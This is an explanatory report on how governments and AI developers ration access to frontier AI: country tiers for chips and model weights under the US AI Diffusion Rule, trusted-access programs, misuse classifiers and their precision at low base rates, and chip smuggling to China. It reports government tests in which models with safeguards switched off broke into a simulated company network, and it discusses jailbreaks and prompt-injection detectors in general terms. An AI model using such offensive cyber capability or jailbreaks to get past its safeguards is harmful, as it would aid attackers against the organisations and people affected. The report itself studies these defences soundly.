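# Deciding which users and countries get access to frontier AI capabilities

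## What is being restricted, and how an access rule can be judged

Governments and AI companies give different countries and users different levels of access to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some countries cannot freely buy the chips that run them. In June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals from accessing two models made by the AI developer Anthropic. OpenAI, another developer, runs a trusted-access program that gives vetted users help with security work its models would otherwise refuse.

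Most of these rules stem from concern about misuse, rivalry between states, or both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally directing an AI system to cause harm against its developer's intent. Rivalry may lead a government to try to slow another country's AI industry or army, regardless of what individual users there intend. A rule can address one concern and do little about the other.

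### One capability, two uses

Dangerous computer security capabilities are hard to restrict because honest people use them too. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. A tool that automates this work helps anyone who has it, and a tester and a criminal may type exactly the same request. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a framework for giving defenders better access than attackers, matches offensive skills with defensive ones. Writing malware corresponds to writing security tools, and finding a way into a system corresponds to finding and fixing the vulnerability.

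In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether three OpenAI models could attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built, without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth.

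*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research systems, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on its machines. AISI had not deliberately left a route through it. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no credentials for it, and was given only the goal of obtaining the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research systems' administrator account. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The first model to complete any of AISI's simulated company attacks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so as recently as April, against a small and weakly defended network.

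Some conditions made the task easier than a real break-in. No human defenders watched the network, AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI also noted that a bigger budget or a human steering the model might improve the results. The most important condition for decisions about access is that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs measured what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get out of them.

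A bank's security team and an extortion gang would both pay $168 for such a run against the bank's systems. *Asymmetry by Design* argues that restrictions cannot fully keep adversaries from similar capabilities, because they can use openly available models just behind the frontier, steal better ones or build their own. So if attackers and defenders are both refused access, the defenders who obey the restriction fall behind. Defenders already seem slower to adopt AI. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September 2026 that they cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). The British government is trying out frontier models for its own defence, as *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes. If refusing everyone and admitting everyone are both unattractive, somebody has to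 choose among users.

### What can be withheld, and who controls it

Developers train and run large models on specialized chips. Governments control these chips through export law, which requires sellers to get a licence before shipping certain chips to certain countries. The United States has most of this power because American companies design most of the leading chips. Chip makers and cloud companies have to apply the rules to their customers. Because a chip runs whatever its owner loads onto it, withholding chips limits how much AI a country can build or run, whatever the use. After delivery, the seller generally cannot see what the buyer does with the chips.

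Model weights are the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, make up a working AI model. The developer controls them as long as it keeps them secret. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines without an account or monitoring, and can often remove the safeguards with a little further training. For that reason, Shah and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treat the theft of weights as a separate problem from misuse by customers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back.

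Hosted use keeps the weights on the servers of the developer, or of a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, while customers send in prompts and receive answers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the control this leaves with the host. Even if a customer runs all the surrounding software, every call to the model passes through the vendor, which logs it against an account. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes this account identity from a full know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a provider verifies who a customer is and who owns or controls it. Even without that check, a host can close an account on the day it finds a problem. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) builds on these controls, proposing that developers offer the most capable systems only through hosted interfaces or structured agreements, with identity checks, logging and the power to revoke access.

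A developer can also give two customers the same hosted model with different refusals. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests and adds misuse classifiers, which are programs that score prompts or answers for signs of prohibited use. It can then make these safeguards stricter for some accounts than for others. OpenAI makes its Astra model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, while a trusted-access program allows more requests from approved accounts. A user who loses this kind of access loses the extra help but keeps ordinary use of the model, so it is the mildest of the four things to withhold. The restriction works only as well as the refusals do. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, which are inputs built to get a model past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

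### What a gatekeeper can know about a user

Nobody can observe intent directly, so gatekeepers infer it from where users come from, who they are, what they say they want and what they do.

A user's nationality and location are evidence of which government can pressure them and which courts can act against them if they break the rules. This evidence is relevant to rivalry between states, but a company can infer much less from it about any one person's intentions.

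Vetting involves checking an applicant's identity and record. For organizations that want advanced cyber capabilities, *Asymmetry by Design* suggests a baseline of no history of malicious behavior, no major regulatory violations, working oversight of how staff use AI, and experience in resolving security incidents. A good record is evidence that an organization has behaved well and has something to lose, but it is little help in predicting whether an employee will turn against the organization or a thief will take over its account.

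A declared purpose mainly shows what a user is willing to put in writing. It helps a provider sort honest applicants by intended use, but a dishonest applicant can copy their wording. The declaration is stronger evidence if the provider can compare it with later use, or if lying carries a penalty.

A user's observed behavior is the evidence closest to the harm. Shah and colleagues list the information a monitor can use, including the prompt, the model's first answer, the user's past conversations, other users' conversations and background information about the user. But a developer can observe behavior only after access has begun, and only if the model is hosted. Anyone who sells chips or hands over model weights has to base the decision on the recipient's origin, record and stated purpose.

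### Accuracy, and why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

Judging any of these criteria takes three tests: accuracy, fairness and ease of evasion. Accuracy itself needs three numbers.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of malicious users or requests that a check catches.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of legitimate users or requests that it wrongly blocks or flags.
- **Precision** is the share of those flagged who really are malicious.

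Models with the same overall score can have very different false positive rates. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for detecting employees who threaten their own organization, two language models both scored 0.80 on the main measure of their verdicts. One had a baseline false positive rate of 2.1% and escalated three people, while the other had a rate of 81.3% and escalated 41.

Precision depends on the check and also on the base rate, the share of all users who are malicious before anyone checks them. Bayes' rule gives the relation, most simply in terms of odds:

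posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before the check, that a user is malicious, and the posterior odds are the same odds after the check flags the user. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a flag is among malicious users than among legitimate ones, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate.

A hypothetical service has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. A check with 95% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 95 of the malicious accounts and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 legitimate ones. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, is 95 out of roughly 10,095, or about 0.9%. Bayes' rule gives the same result, since prior odds of 1 to 99,999 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 950 give posterior odds of about 1 to 105.

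The same check does far better where misuse is more common:

| Malicious accounts before the check | Precision of a flag |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

Real detectors show the same pattern. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) covers detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text a model reads. For one detector, it calculates a precision of 89.3% when one input in ten is an attack, 43.1% at one in a hundred and 7.0% at one in a thousand. All three figures correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 75, so precision falls only because attacks make up a smaller share of the traffic. At the invented service's base rate, about one in 1,300 of the detector's flags would be right.

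Better engineering can help, but as bad cases get rarer, a check needs a much lower false positive rate to keep the same precision at the same sensitivity. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting fraudulent websites, makes this general point. For half of the flags in the invented example to be right, the check could wrongly flag only 95 legitimate accounts in the whole service, or about one in 105,000.

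A check with 0.9% precision can still be useful. A flag raises the chance that an account is malicious from one in 100,000 to about one in 106, which may well justify a closer look. At five minutes a case, reviewing every flagged account would take about 840 hours. Closing them all automatically is much harder to defend, unless a single missed malicious user could do enormous harm.

The same arithmetic applies to criteria that involve no software, such as nationality. If a nationality were ten times as common among malicious users as among legitimate ones, banning it would, at the same base rate, shut out about 10,000 harmless people for each malicious one. In practice nobody knows the base rate well, because nobody can count the malicious users whom every check misses.

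### Fairness

The 10,000 people in the invented example are unlikely to be a random sample, because errors tend to affect people whose legitimate work looks like misuse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, with attacks making up 2% of cases, one detector's precision was 11.7% when all the other cases were plainly benign and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. For a cyber classifier, the hard cases are likely to include the work of penetration testers and security researchers, whom differential access is supposed to favor. Error rates may also differ by language. *SITO* (2026) measures a commercial text-safety service separately in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. Without such separate counts, a provider could not tell whether one group of speakers is affected by more of the errors.

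Fairness also depends on whether the criterion is within a person's control. People can change what they type and, over years, build a professional record, but they can't change where they were born. Many criteria fall in between. For example, a water utility or a school could in principle meet a demanding security standard, but *Asymmetry by Design* counts such organizations among those that attackers already target and that often cannot afford even basic protection. A rule that admits only organizations with well-run security departments would exclude them.

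An access rule can also be judged by whether the gatekeeper gives reasons and hears appeals. Where most flags are wrong, an appeal may be the only way for a legitimate user to regain access. But if an explanation is precise enough to help an innocent user correct a mistake, a malicious user can also learn from it what to avoid.

### Ease of evasion

Ease of evasion means how little money and skill it takes to get round a rule. A user whom a provider has barred might buy access through another person's account, find a jailbreak, or switch to an open-weight model. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that in November 2026 the NCSC described attackers who took software written for authorized security testing and ran it on cheap open models or through illegal resellers of access. Neither route takes much technical skill. Finding a new jailbreak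 usually takes more, though others can copy a published one. Shah and colleagues doubt that training can make models totally robust to jailbreaks, and point out that the similar problem for image classifiers remains largely unsolved after a decade and more than 9,000 papers.

Evasion also makes a check less accurate. If half of the 100 malicious users in the invented example move to bought accounts that pass the check, the check catches about 48 of the 100 instead of 95. Legitimate users have no reason to buy accounts, so the 10,000 false flags remain and precision falls by half. A sensitivity that a developer measured on careless offenders may therefore be a poor estimate of how well the check detects careful ones.

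Open-weight models limit what any access rule for hosted models can achieve. In July 2026, The Decoder reported, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months. AISI had put the lag at six to ten months in 2025. It cautioned that the newer figure cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed ones made in spring 2026. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed systems to prepare. If the gap holds, keeping attackers away from a hosted model delays them by some months, and defenders have to find and patch their own weaknesses within that time.

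## Country tiers for AI chips and model weights

In January 2025 the US government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups, capped the AI chips that most of them could import, and restricted exports of the most advanced closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, never enforced the rule and repealed most of it in November 2026. The rule is still an unusually detailed example of how a government might ration AI by country, and later US rules keep parts of it.

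### Who fell in which tier

US controls on AI chips began with China in October 2022 and spread to other countries of concern a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a federal rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the country. Law firms such as Perkins Coie numbered the resulting groups of countries as tiers.

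Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company in Tier 1 could buy chips without a licence if it signed a certification promising not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Its ultimate parent also had to be headquartered in Tier 1, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company did not qualify.

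Tier 3 was Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its existing rules for them, under which it presumed that it would refuse a licence. The same rules applied to any company headquartered in one of those places, wherever it operated.

Every other country fell in Tier 2. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts the number at about 120, but subtracting the countries in the other two tiers from the United Nations' 193 members leaves more than 150. Tier 2 included India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states.

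BIS gave two tests for Tier 1. A country's government had to have taken measures to prevent advanced technology from being diverted to buyers whom the United States wanted to exclude. The country also had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI for the shared security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its allies. In its explanation, BIS then listed the Tier 1 countries without assessing each one against these tests.

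### Caps and small orders, converted into chips

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia lists the peak speed of its H100, a widely used data center chip, as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the worldwide licence requirement began.

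For each Tier 2 country, BIS would presume approval of licences for up to 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027. That is equivalent to just under 50,000 H100s, which matches Perkins Coie's figure for high-end AI chips in general. Once a country reached this cap, BIS would refuse further licences. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could have its cap doubled.

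| Limit in the rule | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 2 country, 2025–2027 in total | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| The same country after government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One buyer's small orders, per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One vetted national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

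The small-order exception let a buyer outside Tier 3 receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. That is enough for a university or a mid-sized company, but far fewer chips than developers use to train a frontier model. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the limit applied to a buyer's orders from all sellers combined, and the buyer had to certify that the order would not take it over that limit. Sellers had to ship directly instead of through distributors, and send BIS the buyer's certificate within 30 days.

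BIS counted only licensed chips towards a country's cap, so these small orders came on top of it. Thirty separate buyers using their full allowance would bring in slightly more computing power in one year than the cap allowed over three. To stop one company from posing as thirty buyers, the rule applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, but it relied on buyers to say truthfully who their parent was and what they had already received.

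Under the rule, chips also stopped counting towards the cap if they broke, were lost, moved elsewhere or went to a new owner. Taken literally, this let a country that had allowed chips to leak abroad import replacements, unless BIS noticed and refused the next licence.

### Larger allowances for vetted data center operators

Companies that wanted to build big data centers could apply to become validated end users, buyers that BIS approves in advance so their suppliers don't need a licence for each shipment. The rule split this status into universal and national versions.

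Universal status was open only to companies with headquarters in Tier 1. One authorization let such a company build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3, but it could place at most 25% of its total computing power outside Tier 1 and at most 7% in any one Tier 2 country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore install up to 250,000 of them across Tier 2, including up to 70,000 in a country such as Malaysia. Those 70,000 would not have counted towards Malaysia's default cap, which was smaller than that.

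Companies from Tier 2 were also eligible for national status, but each authorization covered one country. Several national operators could work in the same country, each with its own ceiling. An operator's ceiling rose every quarter, from about 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS said it set these ceilings about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

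A single vetted operator could therefore accumulate more than six times the computing power that its country could import through ordinary licences. For large buyers, the country cap was mainly a reason to apply for vetting.

The vetting was demanding, with 19 numbered conditions in the text of the rule reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). An operator had to meet a US government security standard for sensitive cloud systems, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Its server rooms could not have windows, and it needed either roving guards around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. It had to disclose Chinese investment above small thresholds, remove advanced Chinese chips from its supply chain, and keep former employees of Tier 3 governments and militaries from entering unescorted. Applicants for national status had to list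 their customers and show that they could prove the chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals between them and nearby secure servers. Their government also needed an arrangement with Washington, so a company could not qualify through its own compliance alone.

### The control on closed model weights

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS chose training computation as the measure because it rises with a model's abilities and because developers budget for it before they start training. It admitted that better measures might appear. BIS would apply a presumption of refusal to licences for companies from outside Tier 1, reasoning that a terrorist group that obtained the weights once might have the model's abilities permanently.

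Tier 1 companies could receive weights without a licence and store them in Tier 2 countries, provided the building met the security conditions. The control also covered weights that foreign developers produced on chips made with US technology. A French company that trained a covered model in France would have needed US permission to send the weights to a company in Brazil.

Open-weight models were exempt from the licence requirement. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the moment. It also exempted every closed model weaker than the best open one, because anyone could download the stronger model instead of stealing the weaker one. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence.

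This floating threshold is sensible, but it would have limited the control to closed models that were ahead of every open one. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which suggests that most models would have stayed subject to the control for less than a year.

### Why BIS ranked countries

BIS assumed that any export of advanced chips or weights carries some risk of theft or diversion, even to a vetted company in an allied country. It pointed to reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips they could not import directly. A worldwide licence requirement at least lets officials see such orders, which a list of banned countries would not cover.

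The rule limited quantities for most countries instead of banning exports because training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips in one place. A few hundred chips in a hospital network or a university are too few for that, so BIS could let small orders through and concentrate on large ones. BIS also argued that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers needed to build abroad to keep their lead, both reasons not to keep all the chips at home.

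BIS also wanted the largest clusters and the newest weights to spread in stages, so that governments would have time to learn what each generation of models could do and prepare for it before the technology became widespread.

The rule governed where companies could train and store frontier models, but placed no new restriction on using them over the internet. A fraudster in Tier 1 or Tier 2 could still send prompts to an American model, so the rule was a tool for rivalry between states and did very little to prevent misuse by customers.

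### The objections

Nvidia opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). In January 2025 the company argued that the rule would control technology already common in gaming computers and weaken American competitiveness. The argument about gaming computers is weak because the rule required no licence to ship chips to destinations outside Tier 3 if the chips were not designed or marketed for data centers.

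A better objection is that the caps could make US chips less competitive. A government that expects to hit a cap may look for another supplier, and once its data centers run on Chinese chips, the United States loses both the sales and the leverage. A defender of the rule could reply that few suppliers could match Nvidia in quality or volume, and that BIS could raise the caps if that changed. The disagreement depends on how many competitive chips Chinese companies could export by 2027, and the rule never ran long enough to test either view. When Commerce abandoned the rule, it also tried to deter the use of Chinese chips. Nextgov reported that, under new guidance, using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls.

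Allies in Tier 2 objected to the ranking itself. The rule put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in Tier 2, which divided the single market. A German company could buy H100s freely but could not resell them to a customer in Poland without American permission. The European Commission said on the day of the announcement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Commerce later adopted much of this complaint, criticizing the rule for "downgrading" dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and export risks.

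The rule gave Poland partial remedies. Poland could double its cap by giving assurances, Polish companies could seek national status, and American cloud companies with universal status could build there outside the cap. But the rule described no procedure by which a country could earn a place in Tier 1. That was a defect for a government that had already tightened its export controls, because it could not find out which test it had failed.

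### What a tier measures

Alliances with the United States explain only part of the list. Every Tier 1 country was a close American partner, but 19 of NATO's 32 members were in Tier 2. Tier 1 also included Ireland, which is militarily neutral, and Taiwan, which has no mutual defence treaty with the United States.

Security practice explains less of how countries were sorted into tiers. A Tier 1 company could fill a data center with chips after signing a certification, whereas a Tier 2 operator with national status needed guards, audits and windowless server rooms, so the Tier 2 building might well have been more secure. Vetting under the rule assessed the security of individual buildings, and a country's tier mainly determined which operators had to be vetted.

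That leaves the risk of diversion, which is closest to the first of BIS's own tests. A country with weak customs checks and many resellers probably loses more chips to diversion, but Tier 2 was too broad to capture this. It covered more than 150 countries, so knowing that a buyer was in Tier 2 was little help in judging that buyer's risk. It gave Iceland and Malaysia the same cap, and in November 2026 BIS singled out Malaysia and four other former Tier 2 countries for their diversion risk. BIS published no diversion rates by country, so nobody outside the government could work out how much more likely a Tier 2 order was to be diverted than a Tier 1 order.

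Tier 3 used a list that the United States had drawn up for arms embargoes. The list includes China and Russia, and the tier makes sense as a way to slow China's AI industry. But the list also includes Haiti and the Central African Republic, where nobody is likely to build a frontier cluster. A university in Haiti could not use the small-order exception, though one in the neighboring Dominican Republic could, and it is hard to see what this refusal protected.

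### From the 2025 announcement to the rules now in force

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

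GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, found that the Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year after Commerce announced that it would not enforce it. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the rule. GAO concluded that the promise not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The law firm Pillsbury warned that companies relying on the promise still had some legal exposure, because the government has five years to bring export cases.

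In the meantime the administration made separate deals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. A GB300 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so each company's allowance exceeded what the Diffusion Rule would have let its whole country import through ordinary licences. The government can tailor the conditions of such a deal to a known buyer, but other countries cannot know in advance what they would have to do to get the same terms, as they could with a published cap.

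The administration also began to favor sellers who offered a complete American system. Under the International Trade Administration's American AI Exports Program, groups of companies propose export packages that cover everything from hardware to applications. A designated package may get faster licence review but is not guaranteed a licence. Favoring these packages rewards buyers for choosing American products and shows little about how safe those buyers are.

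The United States loosened its chip export policy towards China in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit. These include Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the volume sold in the United States, a US laboratory had to test the chips, and the buyer had to screen its own customers. A year earlier, the United States had planned to cap Poland's purchases of similar chips.

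Chips above that level still needed a licence that BIS would normally refuse, so it mattered which buyers counted as Chinese. Since October 2023 BIS had looked at the headquarters of a buyer's ultimate parent as well as the delivery address. The Diffusion Rule had made this test part of its worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, some sellers may have concluded that a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia could now buy without a licence. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that such sales need a licence wherever the subsidiary is, and Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) describes the statement as a reminder that the older rules had applied throughout.

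The headquarters test is more precise than a country tier because it applies to a company wherever it operates. It fails when the company's real owner is hidden, and it doesn't cover a Chinese customer that rents time on someone else's chips.

A general replacement took longer. BIS sent a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). According to the official description, the rule would rescind portions of the Diffusion Rule and create a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI. BIS gave no reason for the withdrawal.

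The formal repeal took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions and the entire classification for model weights. This ends the US control on closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS kept the exception for companies that manufacture and assemble chips, and it still claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that rely on US technology, wherever they are going.

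The new rule still treats countries differently. It restores the licence requirements that applied before 2025 to the embargoed countries and to two other groups of concern, which include the Gulf states. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of diversion risk, with an exclusion for buyers whose ultimate parent is American. A Polish company no longer faces a cap or a licence requirement because of its country, while a Malaysian one needs a licence. This division is easier to defend than Tier 2 because it is based on a particular risk and covers a short list of places. It can still be unfair to an honest Malaysian company, which has to wait for a licence because resellers around it have diverted chips.

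BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the November rule mainly as a way to stop excluded companies from using American chips through data centers in third countries. The new licence requirement applies when a data center provides companies from the embargoed countries or Macau with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. That is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one small buyer import in a year. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

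### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

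The Diffusion Rule made the same two distinctions, restricting copies of the most advanced closed models but not hosted use or published weights. The United States ranked buyers because it controls chips that nearly everyone wants. The Chinese draft instead starts with a list of technologies the government does not want to lose. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

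The draft can do little about misuse while it exempts published technology. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and anyone can download them without declaring a country. If Chinese developers kept their strongest models closed, the controls would cover much more, and attackers elsewhere would have fewer capable models to download.

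## How restricted chips and computing power reach excluded countries

US export rules are meant to deny Chinese companies advanced computing power, but those companies still get some in two main ways. Smugglers bring chips into China in breach of US law. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centers abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Almost all the published evidence is about China, so little can be inferred from it about leakage to other excluded countries.

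### How many chips smugglers have moved

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. For the year before, CNAS (2023) had guessed hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reached the 2024 estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells.

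Selling these chips is legal in China, so dealers look for customers fairly openly and reporters can count them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100. It is much harder to find out how much each one sells. Many sold dozens of chips a month, while one described a single order of 2,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report from a research group that tracks AI computing power, reused this method with ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. Middle values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller give a total of 120,000 chips a year. The low ends give about 8,000 and the high ends 1.8 million, so the result depends heavily on a quantity that nobody has measured well.

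Epoch made a separate estimate from the supply side. It listed the cases in indictments and news investigations, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled the total up for undetected smuggling. The listed cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a newer, faster chip as more than one H100. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of that.

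Epoch's estimate of how many chips were smuggled depends more on the assumed detection rate than on the list of confirmed cases. Epoch assumed that investigators and reporters had found between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with a middle value of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. For every 100,000 chips in confirmed cases, a detection rate of 80% implies a true total of 125,000, and a rate of 10% implies a million.

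The supply side gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the seller count gave 700,000. Epoch combined them into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its comparison with earlier work, in numbers of chips, looks like this:

| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000–800,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 191,000–1,012,000 |
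| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 |

Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch used the CNAS method for half of its own, so the agreement between the three figures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three are probably wrong in the same direction.

Customs records provide evidence independent of dealers and indictments. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per chip in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 100,000 chips. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording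 where goods came from.

### What prosecutors allege

The largest US case involves Super Micro's servers, which contain Nvidia chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and Steven Chang, the former head of its Taiwan business. They allege that a front company bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that brokers moved most of them to China. The indictment details $510 million of servers reaching China, all in April and May 2025, so Epoch treated the true amount as uncertain.

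BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before prosecutors announced any charges. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 inspection. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at dummies and that the real machines had already left for China. They also allege that a broker, Willy Sun, helped disguise equipment before a Commerce Department inspection that December. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang remains at large, and prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

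Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with data centers in Malaysia, attracted attention because it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch considered it possible that none of the missing 50,000 had reached China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) later announced charges in December against Shuwei "Sam" Shao for conspiring with Liaw and Chang, including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) identifies Shao as a Chinese electronics executive. Epoch had treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases as separate, so its list may count some servers twice.

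Smaller cases show why a buyer's country is weak evidence of where chips will end up. In a Tampa case, prosecutors say that a company called Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, acted as the buyer for chips bound for China. In a Los Angeles case, the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore, because shipments to either needed no licence at the time. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner over servers worth more than $300 million.

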